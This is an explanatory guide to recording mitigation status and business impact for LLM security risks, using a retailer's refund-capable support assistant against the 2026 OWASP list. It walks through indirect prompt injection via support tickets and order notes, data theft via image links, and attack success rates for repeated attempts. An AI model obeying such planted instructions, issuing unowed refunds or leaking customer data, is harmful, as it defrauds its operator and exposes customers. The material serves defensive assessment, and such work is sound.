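# Recording mitigation status and business impact for LLM security risks, and entering them in a risk register

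## What is recorded, and for which risks?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a plausible continuation or answer. An LLM application is software that sends text to an LLM and either shows the output to someone or carries out an action specified in the output. Organisations that run these applications keep a record of their security risks. For each known kind of risk, an assessor writes down whether it applies, which protective measures exist, what harm it would do to the business and how serious the remaining weaknesses are. The important findings then go into the organisation's risk register, where management weighs them against other risks, such as supplier failures and lawsuits.

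The example in every section is a retailer's support assistant. When a customer writes in, the application assembles one long text for the model from the retailer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the customer's message, descriptions of the tools the model may request, and passages found by searching the retailer's help pages and past support tickets. Engineers call this use of search results retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model then returns text, which may include a reply to the customer, a tool call, or both. A tool call is a request in a fixed format to look up an order, send an email or issue a refund. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request.

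An outside supplier hosts the model, and the retailer has not fine-tuned it (trained it further) on its own data. Refunds of up to $200 go through without anyone's approval, and the payment system holds larger ones for a member of staff to approve.

### One channel for instructions and data

All of the text reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, the small chunks in which a model reads and writes. Eric (2026) points out in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* that the system prompt, the customer's message and the retrieved ticket do not differ in type within that sequence. Anyone who can get text into the sequence can therefore try to give the model orders. Prompt injection is text that makes a model act against its operator's intent. It is direct when a user types it and indirect when it is in material the model reads, such as a web page or a document.

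Databases once had a similar problem, because attackers could type database commands into the fields of a web form. Parameterized queries solved it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs, a software-security vendor, that LLMs have no equivalent, so "every mitigation lowers probability without reaching zero". Steve Wilson, who founded the main public list of LLM risks at the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, said in the same article that three years earlier prompt injection had seemed comparable to the database attack, something developers could largely avoid with care. He said this had proved false and that practitioners now regard prompt injection as unavoidable. In June 2026, OWASP's Ariel Fogel similarly called it an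 "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

An attacker's obvious way into the retailer's system is the store of past tickets, because customers write them. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column by the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, includes a passage in which OWASP describes almost the same case. An attacker plants text in a trusted channel that requires few privileges, such as a support ticket or a feedback form. The model later reads the text and acts on it with its own, higher privileges, doing things the attacker could not have done directly.

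### Threats, gaps and risks

People often confuse the main terms in an assessment. A threat is something that could cause harm, such as a fraudster who writes a ticket containing an instruction to refund a certain customer and hopes the model will later retrieve it. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets the threat succeed, such as the model's tendency to follow instructions wherever they appear. A control is a technical or organisational measure that lowers the likelihood or impact of a risk. For example, the refund software could check that the order exists, belongs to the customer and qualifies for a refund. A gap is a control that is missing, incomplete or untested. The retailer cannot remove the vulnerability, which comes with the technology, but it can close gaps.

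It has two of them:

- Gap A: no software outside the model validates the retrieved text or the arguments of tool calls, such as the order number in a refund request or the address on an email. The $200 threshold is the only check.
- Gap B: nobody reviews the tool calls, and no alert goes off when they look unusual.

The fifth term is risk. According to OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, part of a public catalogue of AI threats and controls, a threat becomes a risk when it exploits one or more vulnerabilities, and its level combines the likelihood with the severity of the harm. A risk scenario describes a risk as a cause, an event and a consequence. For example, a hidden instruction in a ticket leads the model to request a refund that the retailer does not owe, and the retailer loses the money.

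Assessors and managers need different documents. The assessment worksheet covers one system and may hold dozens of findings. The people who build and secure the system write these findings largely for each other. Each row records whether one risk applies. If it does, the row also records its mitigation status (mitigated, partially mitigated or unmitigated), the evidence, the gaps and a first estimate of the harm.

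The risk register covers the whole organisation. OWASP AI Exchange describes it as a repository of all identified risks with attributes such as severity, owner and status, and adds that most large organisations already have one. Each row is a scenario that management can decide on. Gaps A and B are separate findings in the worksheet, but both make the same fraudulent refund more likely or more costly, so they belong to one scenario in the register. Gap A also contributes to another scenario, in which the assistant emails one customer's data to someone else. Copying the worksheet directly into the register would list the refund loss twice and could miss the data leak.

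### The OWASP list of 2026

An assessor needs a starting list of risks, and the usual choice for LLM applications is the OWASP Top 10. The current edition is OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), dated 3 August 2026. It ranks these ten:

1. Prompt injection: input changes the model's behaviour against the operator's intent. The entry now also covers instructions in images, audio and video.
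2. Sensitive information disclosure: the application exposes personal, confidential or proprietary data through an unauthorised channel.
3. Excessive agency: the model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, and damaging actions follow.
4. Supply chain: a model, dataset, software package or add-on from a third party arrives compromised.
5. Data and model poisoning: someone tampers with the data behind the model's training or behind its search index.
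6. Unbounded consumption: the application sets no proper limits on use, so attackers can run up bills, block the service or copy the model through mass queries.
7. Misinformation: false but credible output drives a human decision or an automated action.
8. Hidden context exposure: outsiders extract the system prompt, tool definitions or other text that only the model should see.
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses: flaws in the search layer, which stores texts as lists of numbers called embeddings, let attackers plant results or reach other people's documents.
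10. Improper output handling: software passes the model's output to a browser, database or other program without checking it.

A worksheet should name the edition as well as the entry. LLM07 meant system prompt leakage in the 2025 edition but means misinformation in the 2026 edition, where the system prompt leakage entry has become LLM08 and has a wider scope. The editions are easy to mix up. In August 2026, Eric found that OWASP's own landing page still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, more than a week after the new one had appeared elsewhere on the site.

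Three quarters of the ranking of the ten risks comes from a vote by hundreds of practitioners on what matters most. The other quarter comes from incident data, which the project used for the first time in 2026. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project's leaders gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. They then built classifiers to sort the records into categories, and 6,639 records (about 86%) had enough detail to sort.

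The leaders said the vote had the larger share because the list is a consensus product and one noisy year of incidents should not override the judgment of the whole field. They said the quarter given to evidence was enough to move an entry by a tier where belief and evidence differed widely.

The practitioner vote and the incident record differed most on misinformation. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident record, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by a security vendor. It ranked seventh in the final list, two places higher than in 2025. The vote and the record agreed on sensitive information disclosure.

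### The defense effect

Prompt injection shows a gap in the opposite direction. Voters ranked it first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that it would not have made the top ten by raw incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which security teams put so much work into stopping injection that few clear-cut successes appear in public records, making the danger look smaller than it is. Invicti goes further and concludes that low counts mean the defences are working.

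The explanation matters for more than the ranking, since an organisation can tell itself the same story about its own quiet logs. Four quantities go into the public count:

recorded injections = attempts × share that succeed × share of successes that reach a public database × share of those that the classifiers file under injection

The product is low if any one of the four factors is small. Claiming a defense effect means claiming that the second factor is small. The count alone is not enough to establish this, and the other evidence is mixed.

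Some evidence suggests that defences are not strong, at least inside the model. Wilson said that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Defences around the model, such as tight permissions, could still stop an injected instruction from causing an incident worth recording. But excessive agency rose to third place, supported by incident data, which suggests that many organisations have not kept permissions tight.

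Sensitive information disclosure also does not fit the theory well. Companies have worked to protect customer data for far longer than they have worked on prompt injection. Disclosure still ranks high in the incident record, so effort alone evidently does not keep a risk out of the databases.

The last factor in the product provides a competing explanation. Eric describes a diagram in OWASP's document that sorts the ten entries by their role in an attack, as ways in, amplifiers of the damage or final impacts. Prompt injection is a way in. When a planted instruction makes an assistant leak a customer's address, the victim notices the leak, and the report is likely to describe that. If the classifiers gave such an incident a single label, they would have counted it as disclosure or excessive agency, and injection would look rare however often it succeeded.

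The third factor may also be small, because public vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in widely used products, and a retailer has little reason to disclose that its private assistant paid out a false refund.

Two studies would help to settle the matter: a count of how many incidents in a sample of disclosure and excessive-agency cases began with injected text, and a comparison of how often attacks succeed against similar systems with and without the usual defences. Until then, the low count is weak evidence either way. The top rank may well be right, because the reasons for it are architectural, but it rests on the practitioners' judgment.

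The project cannot have simply averaged ranks. If it had, prompt injection would have scored at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, and sensitive information disclosure, second on both counts, would have taken first place with a score of 2. The project must have either combined something more detailed than ranks, perhaps vote totals in which injection led by a wide margin, or counted the defense effect itself in injection's favour. Invicti calls that effect the main reason the entry kept its place.

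The third factor applies to the retailer because nobody looks at the assistant's tool calls while Gap B is open. The retailer would therefore count almost no successful injections, however many occurred.

### A general ranking does not rate one system

The list ranks risks across a whole field and does not account for what a particular system reads, what it can do or who can reach it. A system's own exposure depends on these, so it can differ widely from the ranking. In the retailer's Gap A, for example, tool arguments pass unchecked from the model to the refund software. This is improper output handling, ranked last of the ten entries. An assessor who stopped after the first five would miss half of the gap.

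The risk fell in the ranking even though its scope grew in 2026. The engineer Advait Patel told ReversingLabs that it fell because "everything above it got more urgent". Practitioners also disagree about the entries near the top. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, doubts that excessive agency deserves its rank. He argues that an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own faults, so limiting that agency makes the system less secure.

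The diagram of ways in, amplifiers and impacts is a better guide to priorities than the rank numbers. The same injected sentence can produce a rude reply or a stolen database, depending on which amplifiers are present. Eric concludes that there is no general answer to which entry to fix first, because an organisation must first decide which impact it most needs to avoid.

The ten entries are not complete either, and OWASP AI Exchange describes the Top 10 as a quick awareness tool that leaves things out on purpose. In the 2026 edition, OWASP also distinguished a model that serves as a component of an application from one that acts autonomously, with tools, memory and downstream consequences. A separate list, the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, has covered autonomous models since December 2025. The retailer's assistant issues refunds, so its assessors should go through both lists, but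 the ten LLM entries are enough to show the method.

### Deciding what applies

OWASP AI Exchange offers questions for narrowing a general catalogue of threats to a short list for one system. The assessor first asks whether a threat can arise at all, given how the system is built, and then whether the harm would be bad enough in this use to need treatment. The Exchange's editors report seeing many organisations protect themselves against threats that did not matter to them, such as theft of training data that was not sensitive.

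For the support assistant the questions run as follows.

Direct prompt injection applies if an attacker can give the model input and the output could do harm. The assistant meets both conditions because customers type to it and it issues refunds. Indirect injection applies because the application inserts old tickets, which are untrusted data, into the prompt. An attacker only needs to get text into the ticket store and never has to talk to the assistant during the attack. The customer whose question later brings up that text will not see it.

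The supplier trains the model, so the retailer addresses the risk of poisoned training data by choosing and checking the supplier, and has no training data of its own that could leak. But the application searches stored documents, so the assessor must treat that store much like training data. Every customer can add to it, not just trusted engineers. The assessor must also check whether the search respects the access rights of the original documents. If it does not, one customer's question may retrieve another customer's ticket.

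The Exchange's question for unsafe output is whether the model produces text that other software displays or uses. The model writes emails and the arguments of refund requests, so this risk applies. Resource exhaustion applies to every system, and the Exchange has no question for it.

The most important question is whether a system meets three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through its model: the attacker's text reaches the model, the model can reach sensitive data, and the model can send data out. The programmer Simon Willison has called this combination the lethal trifecta. The support assistant meets all three conditions because it reads tickets that an attacker could write, has access to order records, and can send email.

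A risk may not need treatment if one of the conditions for harm is missing. OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of a system that is theoretically open to indirect prompt injection but has no way of sending data to an attacker. If the organisation's only concern is a leak of company data, the threat "remains theoretical" and the risk does not need treatment.

The reasoning is sound, but it depends on two conditions that are easy to get wrong. One is that a data leak is the only concern. A system that can also change records or move money is still at risk even when no data can leave it.

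The other is that no data can leave, and the lack of an email tool doesn't ensure that. The Exchange describes how a manipulated model can put an image link in its answer that points to the attacker's server, with the stolen data written into the web address. The data is sent when the chat window loads the image, or when the user clicks a similar link. The 2026 edition of the Top 10 now covers, under improper output handling, programs that fetch such addresses automatically. An assessor therefore needs to check what the chat window does with links and images, as well as the list of tools.

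Suppose that the retailer also ran an internal assistant that did nothing except summarise company documents for staff. A usable entry in its worksheet might read:

> Data leak through indirect prompt injection is not applicable because the assistant has no tool that contacts an outside address, and the chat window shows plain text without images or clickable links (checked on the live system). This status no longer holds if anyone adds such a tool or the window begins to display images or links.

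If the same cell contained only "n/a", a later reader could not tell whether someone had examined the question or skipped it, and a tester would have nothing to check. Documenting the rationale is generally good practice, and OWASP AI Exchange notes that the EU's AI Act makes it mandatory.

The worksheet includes a reversing condition because these systems change often, and an update to the model, a prompt, a tool or a source of documents can invalidate earlier evidence. For example, a developer who turns on image display to make answers look better is unlikely to think of it as a security decision. If the worksheet lists image display as a change that would reopen the question, the person who approves the change may notice.

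### Supplier and deployer

When the model is hosted, the supplier runs the model and its servers, so some controls are out of the retailer's reach. According to OWASP AI Exchange, the customer is still responsible for the security of the application, the prompts, the retrieved data, the tools' identities and permissions, output handling and monitoring. Gaps A and B are both among the retailer's responsibilities, so it cannot wait for the supplier to close them.

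An organisation that runs a third-party model on its own machines takes on more responsibilities, including the integrity of the model files. One that trains a model is also responsible for the data and the training process, while fine-tuning a hosted model splits responsibility between the organisation and the provider. Many products mix these arrangements, so a single label for the whole product would be wrong for some components. The Exchange therefore advises recording responsibility for each component.

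When the supplier is responsible for a control, the deployer needs to ask for evidence that it works. For direct prompt injection, the deployer reviews tests that the supplier or others have run, and commissions tests if none exist. For customer data, the deployer finds out where the model runs, what the supplier logs and how long it keeps the logs, because a hosted model must receive its input in readable form. Suppliers are often not very open about their countermeasures. If the answers stay unclear, the deployer can accept the risk, add its own protections or do without the supplier. A risk still applies when the supplier handles it, so its row in the register should name the supplier as the owner of the control and cite the evidence, rather than say "not applicable".

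The law may put more pressure on suppliers than on deployers. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours. But Constantin (2026) observes in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* that the Act governs products, not how a company deploys an agent. A company can still connect a model with no reportable flaw to a refund tool that pays anyone.

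Constantin reports that Wilson recommends four measures, all of them the deployer's responsibility: read-only tools instead of general connectors, requests that run under the user's own limited identity, a point between the model and other systems where software enforces policy, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. Wilson is also an executive at Exabeam, a security company, and Constantin advises readers to keep both roles in mind. OWASP's own document makes the same recommendation more bluntly: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled."

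### The ten risks and the support assistant

All ten entries apply to the retailer's assistant, at least in part. They are so broad that they would also apply to almost any other application with tools and a search index. The useful exclusions are particular threats within an entry. For each risk, the table gives the verdict, any exclusion and the condition that would reverse it, and the relevant gaps.

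| Risk (2026 edition) | Applies? | Why | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Yes, direct and indirect | Customers type to the model, and it reads old tickets that customers wrote | A, B |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | Yes. Excluded: leaks of the retailer's own training data; reverses if it fine-tunes a model | The model can reach order records and tickets, and it can send email | A, B |
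| 3. Excessive agency | Yes | The assistant refunds up to $200 and emails customers without approval | A, B |
| 4. Supply chain | Yes; the supplier holds many of the controls | The retailer depends on a hosted model and on third-party software, and must check the evidence for both | None |
| 5. Data and model poisoning | Yes, for the search index. Excluded: fine-tuning data; reverses if the retailer fine-tunes a model | Any customer can add text to the index by opening a ticket | A |
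| 6. Unbounded consumption | Yes | Each message sets off paid model calls, and possibly chains of tool calls | B |
| 7. Misinformation | Yes | A wrong answer about returns can mislead a customer or trigger a wrong refund | A, B |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | Yes | The system prompt and tool definitions show an attacker what the assistant can do | None |
| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | Yes | One index holds tickets from many customers, and a search may cross from one to another | A |
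| 10. Improper output handling | Yes | Model output becomes refund arguments and the text of emails | A |

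## When does a risk count as mitigated, partially mitigated or unmitigated?

All ten risks apply to the retailer's assistant, so every row of the worksheet needs a mitigation status. Without agreed definitions, two assessors may look at the same $200 refund threshold and record different statuses, one "mitigated" and the other "partially mitigated". The definition of each status should therefore state what an assessor has to show before using it.

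OWASP has already published usable wording in its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), a method for scoring security flaws in AI agents. Version 0.8, of March 2026, sorts mitigations into three levels:

- No or weak mitigation: mitigations are "absent or ineffective".
- Partial mitigation: some mitigations exist, but they are incomplete, they do not take effect reliably, or nobody has validated them against realistic misuse or attacks.
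- Strong mitigation: effective mitigations are in place, someone has validated them, and they hold consistently in real operation. Where applicable they also fail closed, which means that if the check itself breaks down, the action does not go ahead.

A risk counts as unmitigated by default. OWASP says mitigations in AI agents are often incomplete, easy to bypass or unvalidated, so anyone who claims a higher level of mitigation has to prove it.

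AIVSS is not quite consistent about untested controls. Under the definitions above, an untested control counts as partial mitigation, but the passage on the default requires "effective, validated mitigations" before an assessor may choose anything above the lowest level. The sensible reading depends on what the evidence proves. The risk counts as partially mitigated if the configuration shows that a software check is switched on, but the default applies if the only evidence is an engineer's recollection.

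With that settled, the three statuses can have these definitions:

- Mitigated: every known path to the harm has a working control, and the controls hold even if the model does what the attacker wants. Someone has tried to get round them on the version now in use and failed, and there are signs that they operate on live traffic.
- Partially mitigated: at least one control demonstrably operates and lowers the likelihood or the impact. But a path is still open, or a control can give way under attack, or nobody has tested it.
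- Unmitigated: no control operates on any path, or tests have shown that the controls do not work, or nobody can produce evidence that they exist.

"Mitigated" does not mean that the risk is zero. Some risk remains, and a manager still has to accept it.

### Why the status belongs to the scenario

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) manual for assessing security controls, Special Publication 800-53A, breaks each control into "determination statements". The assessor gives each statement one of two verdicts, "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", according to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5 2.4.3*, a commercial guide to the manual.

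*Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) defines both verdicts for procedures taken from that manual. "Satisfied" means the result is fully acceptable. "Other than satisfied" means there may be something to fix, or the assessor could not get enough information to decide. Missing evidence therefore counts against the control, much as it does under the AIVSS default.

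The NIST verdicts apply to statements about controls, not to risks. Take the statement "the payment system holds every refund above $200 for approval". An assessor checks the settings, requests a $250 refund, sees the system hold it and writes "satisfied". The verdict is correct, but an attacker who requests $199 still gets the money. A risk scenario can remain open however many statements are satisfied, if none of them concerns the path the attacker takes.

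The same control can also prevent one scenario and do nothing about another. If the refund software checked who owns an order, it would stop refunds on other people's orders, but the assistant could still email a customer's address to a stranger. The two systems work well together if the assessor gives each control a NIST verdict and then gives the scenario one of the three statuses.

### Finding the paths and the controls

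The assessor starts from a written scenario, such as the fraudulent refund. The attacker's text can reach the model in at least four ways:

- The attacker types it into the chat.
- A past ticket contains it, and the search retrieves the ticket.
- An order record contains it. Customers fill in free-text fields such as delivery notes, and the order lookup returns those notes to the model.
- A help page contains it, because someone has broken into an editor's account.

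Assessors can easily miss the order record because it comes from the retailer's own database and looks trustworthy, but it can contain text written by an attacker. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which participants attacked AI agents. In the tool-using scenarios, the organisers put the attack text in fields such as "message" and "review" within the data that tools returned.

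For each path, the assessor writes down the control and where it takes effect. There are three main places.

The first control is the retailer's system prompt, which tells the model to refund only orders that qualify and to ignore instructions in tickets. This control depends on the same model that the attacker is trying to fool.

A filter is a separate program that inspects text on its way into or out of the model. Some filters look for known phrases, such as a demand to ignore previous instructions. In the December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns against relying on these, because an attacker can rephrase a sentence in endless ways. Filters that use a trained model catch more rewordings but still miss some.

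The surrounding software can enforce a rule itself. Before paying, the refund software could look up the order in the database and refuse if the order belongs to someone else. The wording of a ticket can't change the result of that lookup. All four paths end at the refund tool, so one good check there covers all of them and any other path to the tool that nobody has thought of yet, while a filter on the ticket search would cover only one.

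### What counts as evidence

Ross and Pillitteri list three ways to gather evidence: examining documents and settings, interviewing people, and testing controls. Testing a control means running it under specified conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do.

For the ownership check, an assessor could read the configuration, ask the engineer how the check identifies the customer, and then request a refund on another customer's order. The test matters because a check can be switched on and still fail to stop an attacker. For example, if the software takes the customer's identity from a field that the model fills in, an attacker could pass the check by getting the model to enter the order owner's name.

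A log of refused refunds shows that the check runs on real requests, which a test cannot show because it happens on one day and often on a copy of the system. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed calls may reveal them early. Because of Gap B, the retailer cannot spot attacks and also lacks the logs that would support a better status elsewhere.

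The assessor also needs evidence that human approval works. If staff see only the model's summary of a case, they may approve a large refund based on text that an attacker helped to write. The assessor should check that the order details on the approval screen come straight from the database.

Three rules settle most of the difficult cases.

A planned control does not change a risk's status until it is in place. If the retailer plans to add the ownership check in January, an attacker can still exploit its absence in December. The plan belongs in another column, with an owner and a date. Marking the row "partially mitigated" early would make the work look less urgent, and it might be delayed.

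A risk counts as partially mitigated at most if its control is untested. The same may be true of a tested control if the testers only replayed old attacks. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers adapted to defences with a reported attack success rate of 0% and easily bypassed them.

A risk is still unmitigated if the only measure against it is an untested instruction in the prompt. This is stricter than the AIVSS wording, under which any incomplete and unvalidated mitigation could count as partial. Nearly every LLM application has a prompt that tells the model how to behave, so if untested instructions counted, hardly any risk would be unmitigated. An instruction only changes how likely the model is to misbehave, by an amount that is unknown until someone measures it, whereas a software check applies the same rule to every request and its configuration shows what that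 rule is.

Under these rules, the refund scenario is partially mitigated because the payment system has been shown to hold large refunds but lets small ones through without limiting their number. The scenario in which the assistant emails customer data to a stranger is unmitigated because only an instruction in the prompt forbids it.

### Can prompt injection ever be mitigated?

David C's main argument is based on LLMs having no built-in separation between instructions and data. Training a model to favour its operator's instructions, or marking some text as data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as parameterized queries mitigate database attacks.

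The post compares an LLM to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with lower privileges tricks into using its higher privileges for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and says risk owners should treat prompt injection as a residual risk that no product will remove. If a system cannot tolerate that risk, it may be a bad use for an LLM.

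OWASP's 2026 list also advises designers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, according to Infosecurity Magazine. AIVSS scoring reflects the same assumption, since even strong mitigation lowers a score by no more than a third. On this view, a register entry that says "prompt injection: mitigated" is wrong for any application that reads text from outsiders.

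The opposing view is that the rating in this row measures the wrong thing, because a fooled model doesn't hurt the retailer until it does something harmful. If the model can no longer take the harmful action, or the data has no way out, the scenario is closed even though the model is as easy to fool as before. OWASP AI Exchange applies this reasoning when it treats a data leak as theoretical in a system that cannot send data out.

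David C's practical advice supports this second view. The post recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. It also endorses a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. Under that rule, the assistant handling a customer's message could see only that customer's orders and request only refunds the customer could claim anyway, so an injected instruction would gain the attacker nothing new.

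The two sides largely agree on the engineering. They disagree about what to name in the row, and each choice has a drawback for the record.

If the row names the attack, its status can never be better than "partially mitigated". That status is accurate but not very informative, because it stays the same even after the retailer spends a year fixing its tools, and managers soon learn to ignore an entry that never changes.

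If the rows name scenarios, readers can see progress, but the list may be incomplete. For example, a developer might give the assistant a tool for changing delivery addresses, which a fraudster could use to redirect parcels, and every existing row could still keep its status.

The retailer should keep both general and scenario rows. A general row for prompt injection stays at "partially mitigated" or "unmitigated" for as long as the model reads outsiders' text and can act on it. It serves as a reminder to write a new scenario whenever someone adds a tool. The scenario rows can reach "mitigated", and management can use them to see where spending has reduced risk.

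### How often attacks succeed

A third possibility is that models become so hard to fool that their resistance alone is enough. Published attack success rates have fallen a lot, but they vary widely from test to test.

In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Each participant saw the conversation so far, knew the exact harmful action to aim for, and wrote text for one place in the material that the model would read. The settings included online shopping, coding and controlling a computer screen. The success rate per attempt averaged 3.2% and ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

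That average divides the 8,648 successes by all attempts, including drafts that participants never submitted for judging. Of the 67,634 submitted attempts, 12.8% succeeded. A criminal who can rehearse on a similar assistant before opening a ticket with the retailer may succeed at a rate closer to 12.8%.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve in a single turn, because real attackers know less about their target. The retailer's risk could still exceed that bound. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if it also left no trace in the model's final reply. An attack that issued the refund and openly mentioned it would have counted as a failure, even though the retailer would have lost the money. The bound also doesn't cover attackers who can write to the assistant repeatedly.

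*INFUSE* (October 2026), an automated benchmark, found higher rates. A judging model counted 19.6% of attack runs as successful, while a rule-based check counted 15.4%. This four-point gap shows that the result depends on how success is defined. Success varied substantially from task to task. The tested models had no added defences, and some were old or small, such as GPT-4o-mini.

Anthropic has published attack success rates for several settings. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, VentureBeat reported. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. In another coding test, an automated attacker that adapts to its target succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts without Anthropic's safeguards and 2.09% with them, according to VentureBeat.

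Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, did much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a general test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

This is real progress, but even with zero successes in 129 scenarios, up to 2.3% of the scenarios an attacker might try could still be vulnerable (at 95% confidence). That figure assumes the tested scenarios were a random sample of everything an attacker might try. They were not, because attackers look for the cases that testers missed.

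### Using a supplier's test results

The retailer's supplier may offer figures like these as evidence. A superseded revision of NIST SP 800-53A has a useful test for reusing someone else's results. The assessor asks whether the evidence is credible, whether the earlier analysis was appropriate, and whether the results apply to the system as it runs now.

Judging whether a claim of mitigation is credible involves reading past the summary. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in a system card that its Mythos 5 model had achieved the best result so far on an outside prompt-injection benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* objected that, despite the reassuring headline, the system card also shows the model and its safeguards blocking injection less well. Both can be true, since they may refer to different tests. A customer who read only the headline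 would not know to ask which test resembled its own application.

The bigger problem for the retailer is that a browser test does not cover an assistant with its own prompt, ticket search and refund tool. OWASP AI Exchange warns that "the model is not the system" and advises recording the data, threat model, model version, configuration and operating context with every test result. The browser test is evidence about only one control, the model's own resistance, so the retailer would need to attack the complete assistant to learn more.

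The supplier should at least be able to provide recent figures. Gray Swan held six rounds of its competition between late 2025 and August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The competition's scenarios include unintended financial transactions, which makes them more relevant to the retailer than most tests.

### What happens after a hundred attempts

A success rate per attempt understates the danger if the attacker can keep trying. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. So:

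chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. An attacker could make those hundred attempts by opening support tickets, which costs almost nothing. Anthropic's browser extension had a success rate of about 1% against an attacker who combined several known techniques, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes that rate as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem.

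Real attempts are not independent, however, so the formula can be far off. The table compares its predictions with measured results for two models. The results for the first model come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for the second come from VentureBeat.

| Model and test | Rate for 1 attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
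| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates the share of broken scenarios because some targets are much harder than others. If 90 out of 100 scenarios are impossible to break and the other ten can be broken on 10% of attempts, the average success rate is 1%. After 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker has almost certainly broken the ten weak ones and none of the others. The share broken is then 10%, but the formula gives 63%.

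The expected number of successes is n × p, whether or not the attempts are independent. For a randomly chosen scenario, that is one success per hundred attempts. But if the retailer's refund tool is one of the weak scenarios, the retailer should expect about ten fraudulent refunds from the same hundred attempts, and it cannot tell from the average whether the tool is weak.

The retailer's ticket search creates another kind of dependence between attempts. One planted ticket may come up in a hundred conversations, and because all of these attempts use the same text, they tend to succeed or fail together.

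Attempts can also fail to be independent in ways that help the attacker, because people learn from failed attempts and can repeat an attack once it works. In the competition, the overall success rate stayed roughly constant as attempts increased, but that rate combines many people and scenarios, and participants were free to move on to something else. Dziemian and colleagues also found attack strategies that worked on 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so an attacker can start with methods that have already worked elsewhere.

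In the formula, a filter lowers p, but its benefit shrinks as n grows. In the graphical-interface test, safeguards only reduced the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Monitoring limits n. If an alert led the retailer to block an attacker after ten attempts, a 1% success rate per attempt would give about a 10% chance of success instead of 63%. This works only if failed attempts look unusual and someone responds to the alert, and neither is true while Gap B is open.

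A low measured rate can support "partially mitigated", but even a very low one should not support "mitigated" by itself, because a test only measures success by the attackers who took part. Someone may invent a better attack, or the supplier may replace the model. A rule in the refund software, by contrast, does not depend on the attacker's wording. Software has bugs too, but a programmer who finds one can fix it for every future request.

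### The support assistant's statuses

Some of the rows depend on a few more facts about the retailer. Its installer blocks any software package not on an approved list, and it blocked an altered package in a test. The supplier has provided a current audit report on the hosted model. The system prompt and tool definitions contain no passwords or customer data. The retailer has also set a monthly spending limit for model calls.

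| Risk and scenario | Status | Evidence now | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection (general row) | Partially mitigated | The payment system holds refunds above $200 | It cannot rise while the model reads customers' text and can act on it. It falls if the threshold fails a test |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure: the assistant emails order data to a stranger | Unmitigated | Only the prompt forbids it | Software limits lookups to the customer's own orders and emails to the address on the account, and attack tests fail |
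| 3. Excessive agency: an attacker obtains refunds that the retailer does not owe | Partially mitigated | The threshold works, but smaller refunds go unchecked | Refund software checks the order, its owner and eligibility. Attack tests fail, and logs show refusals |
| 4. Supply chain: a tampered package or model gets in | Mitigated | Installer settings and test, and the supplier's audit report | The supplier changes the model without a new report, or an unapproved package installs |
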